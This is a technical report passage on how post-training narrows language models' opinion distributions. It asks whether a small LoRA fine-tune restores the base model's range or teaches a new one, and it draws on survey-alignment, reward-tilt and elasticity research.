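# Does a small fine-tune restore a chat model's lost range of opinions or teach it a new one?

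## How post-training narrows a model's opinions, and what a small fine-tune changes

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In the first phase of training, called pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. In the second phase, post-training, the developer trains the base model to follow instructions and behave as an assistant, turning it into a chat model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

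As a side effect of post-training, a chat model tends to give much the same answer every time to a question that divides people, while its base model gives a spread of answers. A small amount of further training, called a fine-tune, can widen the spread again, but researchers disagree about where the wider spread comes from. The fine-tune may bring back a range of opinion that the base model had and post-training suppressed, which this report calls restoration. Or it may teach the model a range that the base model never had, which is new learning. The difference matters to anyone who uses a model as a stand-in for survey respondents. Restored opinions would draw on the breadth of the pretraining text and might extend to topics that the fine-tune never touched, while newly learned ones depend on what the fine-tuning data contains.

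### Opinion distributions and the distances between them

A model's opinion distribution on a survey question is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible answers. For example, a survey might ask how much people trust the national government and offer four ordered answers: "a great deal", "a fair amount", "not much" and "not at all". One way to measure the distribution is to label the answers A to D, look up the probability of each letter as the next token, and rescale the four probabilities so that they add up to one. Another is to ask the model the question many times, sampling its tokens according to their probabilities, and count the answers.

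The two readings can agree closely. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) compared letter probabilities with the answers from 100 runs per question on the open model OLMo-7B and found almost no difference. The readings can also differ. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) found that the letter probabilities of one 14-billion-parameter base model matched human answers about as poorly as a flat guess of 25% for every option, possibly because the model favoured some positions in the list. For its main results, the study hid the options, collected free-text answers and used a second model to sort them into the survey's categories. With this method, the same base model came closer to the human answers than the flat guess did. A third method asks the model what percentage of people would choose each answer, which tests its information about the public rather than its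 own answers.

Papers on this topic repeatedly use three quantities, illustrated here with invented numbers for the trust question. Suppose the base model assigns probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% to the four answers, and the chat model assigns them 5%, 85%, 5% and 5%.

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability across the answers. It is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of answer i. The base model's entropy is 1.85 bits and the chat model's is 0.85 bits. The maximum for four answers is 2 bits, when each has a probability of 25%.

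KL divergence, Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/qᵢ), is the average number of extra bits it takes to record answers drawn from distribution p with a code designed for distribution q. It depends on the direction of comparison, and is 1.25 bits from the base model to the chat model but 0.98 bits from the chat model to the base model. It also ignores the order of the answers, so a shift from "a great deal" to "a fair amount" counts as much as a shift to "not at all".

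Wasserstein distance takes that order into account. It is the smallest possible total of probability moved times steps moved when turning one distribution into the other. It can be calculated from each distribution's running totals, starting from the left, which are 40, 70 and 90% for the base model and 5, 90 and 95% for the chat model. These differ by 0.35, 0.20 and 0.05, so the distance is 0.60. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) computes its alignment score by dividing this distance by its largest possible value, here 3, and subtracting the result from 1. The chat model here would score 0.80 against its base model.

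### What post-training removes

Grief-Albert and colleagues asked three base models and their chat versions 59 four-option questions on economic matters from a Pew Research Center survey, collecting 100 free-text answers per question. They compared the answers with those of the American public and of six groups within it. The base model came closer to the human distribution, by Wasserstein distance, in every pairing. For the largest pair, Olmo models with 32 billion parameters, the average distance was 0.44 for the base model and 0.64 for the chat model. The chat model did worse than assigning 25% to every answer, which would have scored 0.58. It did so even after the researchers raised its sampling temperature, a setting that evens out token probabilities before each draw, to 1.5.

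When they asked the same two models to state the percentages outright, the order reversed, with 0.35 for the chat model and 0.46 for the base model. So the chat model does contain usable information about the spread of opinion, and its own answers fail to show it. Its answers on behalf of particular groups went wrong in another way: the chat models made the differences between groups about twice as large as they are among people, while the base models shrank them to about 70%. (How faithfully a model takes up a perspective on request is its steerability, which one-sided training can damage separately.)

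The effect also appears outside surveys. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested how well models predict the responses of about 208,000 participants in psychology experiments, and the base model beat its post-trained version in almost every direct comparison. The average effect was small, but it grew over successive generations of the Qwen family. The researchers also checked whether post-training only makes a model more deterministic. If it did, the most probable answer would stay the same and would match people's responses as often as before. It matched them less often, so at least in these experiments, post-training changed which answers were most probable as well as making the model more deterministic.

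*Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) compared OLMo-2-7B at four stages of training and found that its agreement with human answers rose over post-training on the World Values Survey but fell on two other surveys. A model with a narrower range of opinions is not necessarily further from every population, so it seems best to treat range and agreement with humans as separate measurements.

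*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) gives the most detailed account of where in post-training a model loses its range. It studies Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish the training data and the intermediate versions of each model. Olmo 3's post-training has up to three stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other. Finally, in reinforcement learning (RL), it produces its own answers and is rewarded for good ones.

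The study covers 13 models with 7 billion parameters, in three lineages that share one base model. The Think lineage learned to reason step by step from about 2.3 million examples written by only two other models. The Instruct lineage learned to answer directly, from about 2.2 million examples with a wider mix of sources. The RL-Zero lineage skipped SFT and DPO. Each model wrote 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, which ranged from summaries and computer code to contested questions of value. Four metrics scored the variety among the 16:

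- a count of distinct word sequences, corrected for length;
- the average distance in meaning between pairs of answers, where another network turns each answer into a vector and the distance is one minus the cosine between two vectors;
- a classifier's judgement of whether the answers entail or contradict one another;
- the Vendi score, an estimate from the same vectors of how many really different answers the 16 contain.

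By distance in meaning, averaged over the 15 tasks, the stages changed diversity as follows, in percentage points of the base model's score.

| Lineage | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | single stage | 93% |

The same recipe thus reduced diversity at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the data, arguing that SFT on a narrow set of examples from two teachers left little diversity for DPO to remove. This is plausible, but the comparison is confounded because Instruct started SFT from the Think model, which had already been through SFT, rather than from the base model. On the median task, Instruct regained 40% of the diversity lost in Think's SFT. Further training therefore widened a narrowed model, though with millions of examples, and we can't tell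 from the scores whether the model recovered the base model's range or learned the range of its new sources.

Post-training narrows opinions more than the averages suggest. On PRISM, a set of conversations about values and controversial subjects, the base model scored 0.408. After SFT, Think scored 0.100 and Instruct 0.141, so Instruct's broader data recovered only about 13% of the loss. Both lineages finished near 0.09, 78% below the base model. All six RL-Zero models stayed above 0.36, but they are much weaker assistants. They solved 50 to 61% of problems on a school mathematics test, compared with 93% for Think.

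The narrowing of opinions appears to be in the model's weights, so a remedy has to change the weights or work around them. Post-training weeds out wrong answers, which accounts for a good part of the loss in mathematics and code, but this does not explain much of the loss in opinions because questions of value have no set of correct answers. Reasoning before answering does not explain much of it either. With reasoning switched off, Think's score on PRISM hardly moved (0.102 against 0.091). The study reports no recovery on any task, although in its own figures the score for summaries of Reddit posts doubled, from 0.16 to 0.32.

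### What a low-rank fine-tune changes

The usual cheap way to change them is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. A language model consists largely of weight matrices, tables of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every entry. LoRA freezes the original matrix W and learns a correction to it:

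W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The researcher chooses the rank, r, and keeps it small. A reduces the k input numbers to r, and B maps those r numbers to the d outputs. The correction can therefore respond to at most r independent features of the input and change the output in at most r independent directions. With d and k both at 4,096 and a rank of 8, the correction has 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million numbers in W. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the chat model.

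Hu and colleagues offer some support for the idea that a low-rank correction can only bring out what was already in the model. In GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, rank 1 did about as well as rank 64 on a task of translating questions into database queries. They then compared the learned correction with the original matrix, W, in one layer. The correction's main directions were present in W, but weakly, and the correction amplified them about 21 times. They interpreted this as the strengthening of features that pretraining had "learned but not emphasized". Restoring a lost range of opinions would look like this, but their tasks were not about opinion, and W came from a pretrained model rather than a chat model. They also did not expect a small rank to work for every task, and gave the example of a task in a language other than that of pretraining.

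A low-rank update can still store a lot of information. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* calculates that a rank-1 correction to every matrix of Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model, has 3 million parameters. A thousand answers to four-option questions contain at most 2,000 bits, so the correction has ample room to store a new opinion distribution outright. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* reports that LoRA adds prominent new directions to the weight matrices, called intruder dimensions, that ordinary fine-tuning does not. Shrinking them afterwards made the model better at predicting pretraining text, which suggests that they had obscured some of what pretraining taught. The form of the update is therefore compatible with both restoring a lost range of opinions and teaching a new one.

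### Restoration and new learning as claims that could be false

The claim that a base model "could already say" something is almost meaningless unless it specifies how many samples are allowed. A language model turns its internal scores z into probabilities with the softmax function, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Because an exponential is never zero, every answer, including gibberish, has some probability in every model. An answer with a probability of 5% has a 99.4% chance of appearing at least once in 100 samples, while an answer with a probability of one in 100,000 has about a 0.1% chance.

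Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, build this into a definition. The accessible support of a model is the set of behaviours it can produce in practice within a finite budget of sampling, search and training. Training that shifts probability among behaviours inside the set is elicitation, and training that changes the set is creation. They distinguish four regimes:

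- demonstration-covered elicitation, where the base model already produces the behaviour readily and training makes it dependable;
- tail reweighting, where the behaviour is rare but appears under heavier sampling, and training makes it common;
- barrier-crossing discovery, where the behaviour lies beyond a chain of improbable steps, and reaching it takes search, tools or feedback along the way;
- unsupported regimes, where the behaviour is out of reach until new information comes in.

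Their position paper contains no experiments, and they describe accessible support as a diagnostic idea with no single way to estimate it. Their main warning still applies. A gain in performance does not show that the range of behaviours a model can produce has changed, because making a rare behaviour more likely can produce a large gain.

For opinions, the behaviour that a fine-tune elicits or teaches has to be defined as the whole distribution of answers to a stated set of questions and, where it matters, for a stated group of people. Even a narrowed chat model can usually give all four answers to a four-option question. If the behaviour were only giving a particular answer, almost any fine-tune would count as elicitation, including one that taught the model the views of a population it had never represented.

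A fine-tune restores an opinion distribution if the base model produces that distribution within a stated budget (say, 100 samples per question under a fixed set of prompts), the chat model does not, and the fine-tuned model does again. It has not restored the distribution if the base model never came near it within the budget, or if the fine-tuned model follows its training data wherever the data and the base model disagree. A fine-tune teaches a new distribution if the model learns from the training data a distribution that the base model does not produce under the same conditions. One fine-tune could restore the distribution on some questions and teach a new one on others. The budget also limits the precision of these comparisons. With 100 samples, an estimated share of 40% has a standard error of about five percentage points.

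A higher diversity score is not enough to tell which of these claims is true. On the trust question, a fine-tune could raise the chat model's entropy from 0.85 to 1.85 bits, matching the base model. The model may have returned to the base model's 40, 30, 20 and 10%, or it may have moved to 10, 20, 30 and 40%, which has the same entropy but puts the most weight on "not at all". That second distribution is at a Wasserstein distance of 1.00 from the base model, further than the chat model's original 0.60. A flat 25% for each answer has a higher entropy than either, at 2 bits, and is only 0.50 from the base model. Flattening the distribution could therefore be mistaken for a small step towards restoration, even though it carries no information about who thinks what.

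Scores computed from free text have the same weakness, and they sometimes disagree on whether variety rose or fell. On story writing, Karouzos and colleagues found that the Think model's variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. They add that a model could keep a high score while losing whole viewpoints. To tell restoration from new learning, a researcher needs the distributions of answers from the base model, the fine-tuned model and the training data on the same questions. The training data's distribution must also differ from the base model's, because otherwise restoration and new learning would produce the same result.

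## The case that the fine-tune restores what pretraining taught

The argument for restoration starts from the mathematics of preference training, the part of post-training that uses ratings of answers. In its textbook form, this training multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by a factor that depends on the answer's reward. If the factors are known, dividing by them recovers the base model's distribution. Whether a small fine-tune can do this depends on how much the factors vary from one question to the next.

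### How a reward tilts the base distribution

Preference training uses a reward r(y), a number that scores answer y to a given prompt according to what raters preferred. A model trained to maximise reward alone would end up giving the top-scoring answer every time. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which for now is the base model. If p(y) is the base model's probability of answer y and q(y) is the trained model's, training tries to maximise

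Σ q(y) r(y) − (1/β) Σ q(y) log(q(y)/p(y))

The second sum is the KL divergence from the trained model to the base model. A larger β means a weaker penalty. Many papers, including Li and Liu's, put β in front of the penalty instead, so a larger β strengthens it. The logarithms are natural, so the divergence is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the solution step by step. The probabilities must add up to one, so we add a Lagrange multiplier λ for that constraint and set the derivative with respect to each q(y) to zero:

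r(y) − (1/β)(log(q(y)/p(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Rearranging gives log q(y) = log p(y) + βr(y) + a constant, and therefore

q(y) = p(y) exp(βr(y)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. This optimum is unique. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that any other distribution falls short of it by its KL divergence from q, divided by β.

Only differences in reward matter. Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves the optimum unchanged, a property that *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) extends to other kinds of penalty. For two answers a and b, the formula becomes

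log(q(a)/q(b)) = log(p(a)/p(b)) + β(r(a) − r(b))

The last term is the tilt. For a rare answer to overtake a common one, as Li and Liu point out, its tilt has to outweigh the base model's odds against it. Moving the tilt to the other side inverts the formula:

p(y) ∝ q(y) exp(−βr(y))

Suppose a base model answers "agree" 60% of the time and "disagree" 40%, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If chat training tilts the model 4 nats towards "agree", it multiplies the odds by e⁴, about 54.6, and brings them to 82 to 1. The chat model then answers "agree" 98.8% of the time, and a researcher who draws 100 samples will see "disagree" about once. The original odds can still be recovered from the chat model's logits, the scores that softmax turns into probabilities, by subtracting 4 from the logit for "agree". The number 4 contains no information about how many people agree, so the 60/40 split must have come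 from the chat model.

Researchers already adjust tilts in this way when they have both models. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, mix the logits of a reference model and an aligned one, which amounts to choosing what fraction of the tilt to keep. Training a small reasoning model towards such a mixture cut its token use by 55% without hurting its performance. This result concerns the length of reasoning rather than opinions, and fine-tuning from the chat model alone is harder because the tilt must be learned from examples.

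### The condition on which the argument rests

Now suppose the same tilt of 4 nats applies to every question. On a second question, the base model answers "agree" 30% of the time, and the tilt turns this into odds of 23 to 1 in favour. Subtracting 4 nats from the log-odds brings back the 30%. In the strongest form of restoration, a fine-tune would learn this one number from a few examples on any topic and bring back each topic's own distribution, even for topics it never saw.

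If the tilt varies between questions, the same correction can make some answers worse. Suppose a third question has base odds of 1.5 to 1 and a tilt of only 2 nats. The chat model's odds are then 11 to 1, and subtracting 4 nats leaves 17% for "agree", which turns a majority into a small minority. To correct every question, the fine-tune needs information about each question's tilt. That information can come from the training data, in which case the result is hard to distinguish from new learning, or from something the chat model still contains.

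A real tilt probably favours a kind of answer, such as a balanced or an agreeable one, rather than one word or letter across a whole survey. Suppose one direction in the chat model's internal vectors tracks how balanced an answer is, and post-training made the logits respond to it more strongly. A rank-1 LoRA correction could weaken that response on every topic, even though the balanced answer is sometimes the second option and sometimes the third. Its matrix A would pick out the direction, and its matrix B would push the logits back. If post-training rewarded three or four such qualities, a rank of three or four could be enough. But if it taught separate preferred answers for abortion, immigration and taxes, the fine-tune would have to learn the corrections one by one. Experiments that tune very few parameters, or put a base model's layers back into its chat model, provide evidence about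 how concentrated the change is.

The case for restoration requires many topics to share one tilt, or a few. The reweighting formula doesn't guarantee this, because any two distributions that give every answer some probability differ by a tilt, which is the logarithm of their ratio. Li and Liu use this fact to bring supervised fine-tuning under the same formula, by defining the reward as whatever would turn the base distribution into that of the example answers. The algebra is correct, but it would also hold for a chat model that had learned an unrelated set of opinions. The formula becomes informative when a few numbers predict the tilts on many questions, and a researcher could check this on any open model by comparing the answer probabilities of its base and chat versions.

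This weakens the derivation considerably, because supervised fine-tuning seems to do much of the narrowing. In Karouzos and colleagues' Think lineage, nearly all the loss of diversity on contested questions came during supervised fine-tuning, before preference training began. Preference training also usually uses the supervised fine-tuned model, not the base model, as its reference. In that case, subtracting the reward tilt would recover only a distribution that was already narrow. To get back to the base model, the fine-tune must also undo the tilt from supervised fine-tuning, which had no penalty keeping the model close to the base distribution.

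### What happens when training misses the optimum

Real preference training only approximates the optimum. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, as one approximate way to optimise this objective. DPO uses the formula directly to avoid training a separate reward model, but it too learns from limited data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) splits a chat model's excess concentration into a part built into the optimum, which would remain even with unlimited data, and a part caused by limited data, a limited model and imperfect optimisation. The paper does not establish that the optimum is narrower than human opinion, since that depends on the reward and the reference model. Some of the lost range may therefore be error, which subtracting the reward tilt would not undo.

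The argument for restoration can hold even if training misses the optimum, because the chat model still differs from its base by some tilt, and that tilt could be simple. But errors are likely to fall on the unpopular answers, where they barely affect the objective. In the 60-to-40 example, the optimal model answers "disagree" 1.2% of the time. A chat model that never gave this answer would fall short of the optimum by only 0.012/β, or 0.3% of the difference in reward between the two answers. Training therefore puts little pressure on the model to keep "disagree" at 1.2% rather than 0.1% or 0.01%, and each of these would need a different correction.

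Two other papers describe how training might do more damage. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026), which is about image generators, notes that the penalty acts only on samples the model produces, so once the model stops producing some kind of output, the penalty no longer pushes it to resume. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards that only mark an output as valid or invalid. Ideally, training would keep all the valid outputs in the proportions the base model gave them. If the penalty is weak and the model can't represent that ideal exactly, the paper predicts that training will drift towards a few valid outputs and lose the rest of the base model's variety. The prediction is qualitative, but such a drift would destroy what a fine-tune is supposed to restore.

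With more than two answers, the unpopular ones can also lose their order. In the invented question about trust in government, the base model gave the four answers 40, 30, 20 and 10%, and the chat model gave them 5, 85, 5 and 5%. Lowering the logit of the second answer until it returns to 30% leaves 23.3% for each of the others. The result has an entropy of 1.99 bits and is a Wasserstein distance of 0.47 from the base model, hardly better than the 0.50 of a flat guess. The 40, 20 and 10% cannot be recovered from these outputs, although traces of them might survive in the model's internal layers. If the chat model had given the three unpopular answers 8.6, 4.3 and 2.1%, keeping their original ratio of 4 to 2 to 1, the same kind of adjustment would have restored the base distribution exactly. The ratios among a chat model's unpopular answers are therefore worth checking before any fine-tune.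 If they match the base model's, changing one logit can restore the distribution. Otherwise, the missing ratios have to come from somewhere other than the chat model's outputs.

### Elasticity

A second argument for restoration is that further training tends to pull a model back towards pretraining. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this tendency elasticity and derive it from data compression. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because a token to which the model assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits to record. Training a model on several datasets is like finding one code for all of them. In the idealised case, the model's predictions are an average of the datasets' distributions, weighted by dataset size. Ji and colleagues add a small new dataset and calculate how much worse the model compresses each of the old ones.

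They find that the damage to a model's fit to a dataset is inversely proportional to the dataset's size. If pretraining used k times as much data as post-training, a small disturbance harms the model's fit to the post-training data about k times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. They compare this to two springs in series under the same force, where the weaker spring stretches further. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, with 5.93 trillion tokens in the first stage of pretraining and 45 billion in post-training, k would be about 130.

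The proof assumes that response probabilities in every dataset follow a Pareto distribution with the same parameters, so that a few responses are very common and most are rare. Ji and colleagues call this the main limitation of their theory. The theory also seems to me a poor match for how developers train chat models, because it treats the datasets as mixed together, whereas developers train on them in sequence and the latest data has the most influence. Taken literally, the theory would give Olmo 3's post-training a weight of less than 1%, which could hardly have narrowed the model as much as it did.

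Their experiments test two predictions, which they call resistance and rebound. To test resistance, they saved three successive versions of a base model during supervised fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions on later versions' answers and vice versa. Across three Llama models and three datasets, training a later version on an earlier one's answers gave a lower training loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons. The gap ranged from tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721) to substantial (0.2268 against 0.3229). But the two losses were measured on different texts, so some of the gap may exist only because the earlier versions' answers were easier to predict.

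To test rebound, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe replies, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. The models with more positive training scored higher at first but fell faster, and the fall slowed as they approached what Ji and colleagues take to be the pretrained distribution. The pattern was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining, and it also appeared when the negative examples came first. This suggests that a chat model with extensive post-training might still be easy to move back. But the second dataset pushed the score in the direction it moved, and each outcome was a single score for sentiment or safety, so a return to the old score doesn't show that a whole distribution of answers has returned.

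Later work gives this account mixed support. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) found rebound in both directions. Models made safe quickly became unsafe again, and models trained on harmful responses recovered after a few training steps on harmless ones. The paper also compared four safety datasets, from one fixed template to a wide mix of styles, and found that training on narrower data made the later reversal faster. If the same holds for opinions, chat models post-trained on very uniform answers should be among the easiest to widen. The reversal occurred even when the second dataset was Alpaca, a general instruction dataset unrelated to safety. This is better evidence that the reversal comes from the model itself and not from the new data. However, every model had already trained on Alpaca in a warm-up, so some may have been returning to that state and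 not to pretraining.

Huang and colleagues also report an effect that a pull towards pretraining cannot explain. They trained models towards a behaviour, trained them away from it until the score was back near its starting point, and then trained them towards it again. The longer the first round had been, the faster the models relearned the behaviour in the third. So a model can retain traces of a fine-tuning stage that no longer shows in its behaviour. This makes it more plausible that a suppressed range of opinions leaves a trace, but a quick recovery would not establish that the trace dates from pretraining.

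Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct measurement of how close a fine-tuned chat model ends up to its pretrained version, in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. They fine-tuned two chat models on sets of 3,000 harmless instruction examples, then measured each model's KL divergence from its pretrained version and from the original chat model. Some sets contained the examples that called for the largest changes to the model's weights, and others contained examples that called for moderate changes. The large-change examples left both models closer to their pretrained versions, with a divergence of 0.14 rather than 0.18 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.51 rather than 0.68 for Llama-3.1-8B. Even so, Llama remained much closer to the original chat model, with a divergence of 0.14, than to the pretrained one.

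Bach and colleagues describe the demanding examples as mismatches of format, short-answer tasks on which the chat model would normally write at length, so the drift towards pretraining may partly be a return to short answers. This is a particular problem for opinion research, because fine-tuning on survey answers also trains the chat model to reply in a word or a letter. That training could move the model closer to its base version overall without restoring any of the base version's opinions. Bach and colleagues also checked whether the demanding examples pushed the weights back towards their pretrained values, and found modest evidence of this in the last layer (correlations of 0.18 to 0.41) and none in the middle layers.

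### Superficial alignment and the length of a program

The superficial alignment hypothesis is a broader version of the restoration view. It holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and that post-training mostly selects which format and style to use. Critics have objected that "knowledge" is too vague to make the claim testable. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) replaces the term with task complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that reaches a given score on a task. If that length drops sharply when the program can use a pretrained model without counting the model's own length, the model must have supplied most of the information.

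No procedure can compute the shortest length exactly, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues build many programs and keep the best score at each length. Every program is a Python script plus whatever it needs to adapt the model, and the length is the total number of bits. They use three methods:

- storing training examples, compressed with the help of the model itself, and fine-tuning on them when the program runs;
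- storing the weights of a LoRA correction, usually at 16 bits per number;
- storing a compressed prompt with a few worked examples and leaving the model's weights alone.

Standard software libraries don't count towards the length. The results are upper bounds, because a shorter program might exist that nobody has found.

They tested three open models on school mathematics, translation from English to French, and instructions with checkable rules such as "use only lowercase". The pretrained models solved between 2.6 and 29.6% of the mathematics problems unaided, and a program of only 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the largest model to 72.2%. A program of 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a standard translation score. Much of this length may be overhead, since the script alone takes 3,704 bits in the methods that use a prompt. Higher scores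 took longer programs, with the largest model needing about 151 kilobytes to reach 78.4% in mathematics and the best scores on instructions needing a little over a megabyte.

Before post-training, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best mathematics score, 67.6%. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits brought almost no further gain. Vergara-Browne and colleagues take this to mean that post-training makes what pretraining taught easier to reach. They note that post-training had included the training data for the mathematics and instruction tasks, which could explain part of the effect, so they also ran the comparison on two other tasks.

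None of the tasks concerns opinions. Each is scored on how good the answers are, whereas matching an opinion distribution means giving every answer, popular or not, at the right rate. Post-training may even make the base model's spread of opinion harder to reach while making correct mathematics easier to reach.

The method could still be useful here if the task were to bring a chat model within a set distance of its base model's answers. A few numbers would be enough if all questions shared one tilt. If each question had its own tilt, a four-option question would need three numbers, one for each difference in reward, and a table for 1,000 questions would take only 3 kilobytes at 8 bits per number. A program of a few kilobytes is therefore no evidence of restoration if it is scored on the questions it was built from, because it could contain the answers. It would have to bring the chat model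 close to the base model's distribution on questions it contains nothing about. A short program that did this would be strong evidence for restoration, but failing to find one would be weaker evidence against it, because the measured lengths are only upper bounds.

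## The case that the fine-tune teaches a new distribution

A fine-tune can restore only what the base model had. Researchers who simulate surveys usually want to know what share of a real population would choose each answer, and there are reasons to doubt that base models have this information. If a fine-tuned model gives those shares and its base model never could, it most likely learned them from the survey data in the fine-tuning set.

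### What the base model had to begin with

Pretraining text is full of opinions, but it rarely gives the proportion of a group that holds each one. Most people who argue a point in it don't mention their age, income or religion. A model trained to predict this text learns how often people express a view in writing, which can differ from how often they hold it. Suppose 30% of a population supports a policy, and each supporter writes three times as much about it as each opponent. Supporters then produce 56% of the text on the subject, and a model trained on that text would represent the minority view as the majority view.

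*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, an early large-scale check, compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with Americans' answers to 1,498 Pew questions, for the whole public and for 60 demographic groups. On its alignment score, where 1 is a perfect match, the four base models scored between 0.804 and 0.814 against the whole public when the answer options were shuffled. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which had been trained on human feedback, scored 0.682. The base models were closer to the public, but in the main comparison, which kept the options in their usual order, all 60 groups resembled the whole public more than any model did. The base models matched people on low incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics best, and matched widowed people and those over 65 poorly. The study suggested that the models had all learned from similar pools of internet writers.

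The best match in the shuffled test came from the smallest model, ada (350 million parameters), rather than from davinci (175 billion), which fits this explanation badly. Describing a group in the prompt also brought most models somewhat closer to that group, but ada was the exception.

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) offers a simpler explanation. The researchers gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which asks about facts such as sex, health insurance and income. Models of all sizes tended to favour whichever answer was labelled A. Averaging over different answer orders removed this bias, and the base models then gave almost equal probability to every answer, whatever the question. GPT-4 came closest to the human answers, but even its responses were nearer to the census than to equal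 probabilities on only 6 of the 25 questions.

Even answers to a question about a respondent's sex may mean little, since the question has no sensible answer for a model. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated the comparison on opinion surveys and found that models seemed closest to the groups whose own answers were spread most evenly across the options. In the Pew data, those were the low-income, moderate, Protestant and Catholic groups, while widowed people and the over-65s had the least even answers in their categories. A model that had learned nothing about any group would produce the same ranking. If that explains the result, these base models had no opinion distribution to restore, or at least none that shows in the probabilities they assign to the answer letters.

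International comparisons have the same problem. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) prompted eight chat models to state percentages for 144 World Values Survey questions. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, scored 0.90 against the United States and 0.89 against Chile, but only 0.79 against Egypt and Myanmar. They suggested that English and Spanish text dominates the training data. They also found a surprisingly good match with Mongolia, and wondered if the models had learned its opinions indirectly through regional media.

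A year later, in *Speak vs. Know*, the same three researchers (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) found that Mongolia ranked second of 66 countries and regions in alignment with OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, a model that had seen almost no Mongolian text. They attribute the high rank to Mongolia's answers being spread almost evenly across the options, though they do not rule out a real similarity. Both papers tested chat models, so they are only indirect evidence about base models. They do show that a high alignment score can come from the shape of a country's answer distribution, so it should be compared with the score of a guess that gives every option equal probability.

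Defenders of restoration can fairly reply that letter probabilities are a poor way to find out what a base model can say. When Grief-Albert and colleagues collected free-text answers to Pew's economic questions, base models beat the flat guess in 20 of 21 comparisons by Wasserstein distance. The base models also reproduced much of the pattern of disagreement between groups, which a model with flat answers for everyone could not do. The researchers compared six groups in pairs, measuring how far apart each of the 15 pairs was among people and in the model, and ranked the pairs by distance. The rank correlation between people and model was 0.61 to 0.75 for the base models and 0.35 to 0.59 for the chat models.

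The base models were still far from accurate. They beat the flat guess in only 11 of the 21 comparisons by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability and ignores the order of the answers. They tended to put probability near the right answers without getting each answer's share right. So if a fine-tuned model gets the shares right, restoration can't account for all of its improvement over the base model.

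But the extra accuracy may not have come from the fine-tuning data, because chat models can often state public opinion more accurately than their answers reflect it. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found that asking a chat model to describe the distribution produced less than half the error of having it answer as a series of personas. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu and colleagues gave three chat models the persona of each country in turn. The models' stated percentages scored 0.84 to 0.88, against 0.77 to 0.80 for the probabilities they assigned to the answer letters, and the two methods disagreed about the most likely answer on 37% of questions. Translating the prompt can also improve accuracy without adding survey data. In their 2025 study, Liu and colleagues raised the eight models' average match with China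 from 0.81 to 0.84 by translating the prompt into Chinese.

A fine-tune might teach a chat model to answer in line with percentages it could already state. The resulting distribution would be one the base model never produced, although most of the information in it would predate the fine-tune. To detect this, a researcher would need to record the chat model's stated percentages before the fine-tune and check whether the fine-tuned model's answers move towards them on questions outside the training data.

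### How much a small correction can store

Opinion data is small, so the small size of a LoRA correction is weaker evidence for restoration than it may seem. In a model with 7 billion parameters, 32 layers and a width of 4,096, LoRA can be applied at rank 8 to each layer's query and value matrices, which help determine what the model draws from earlier tokens. Each of the 64 corrections then has 65,536 numbers, for a total of about 4.2 million, or 0.06% of the model's parameter count.

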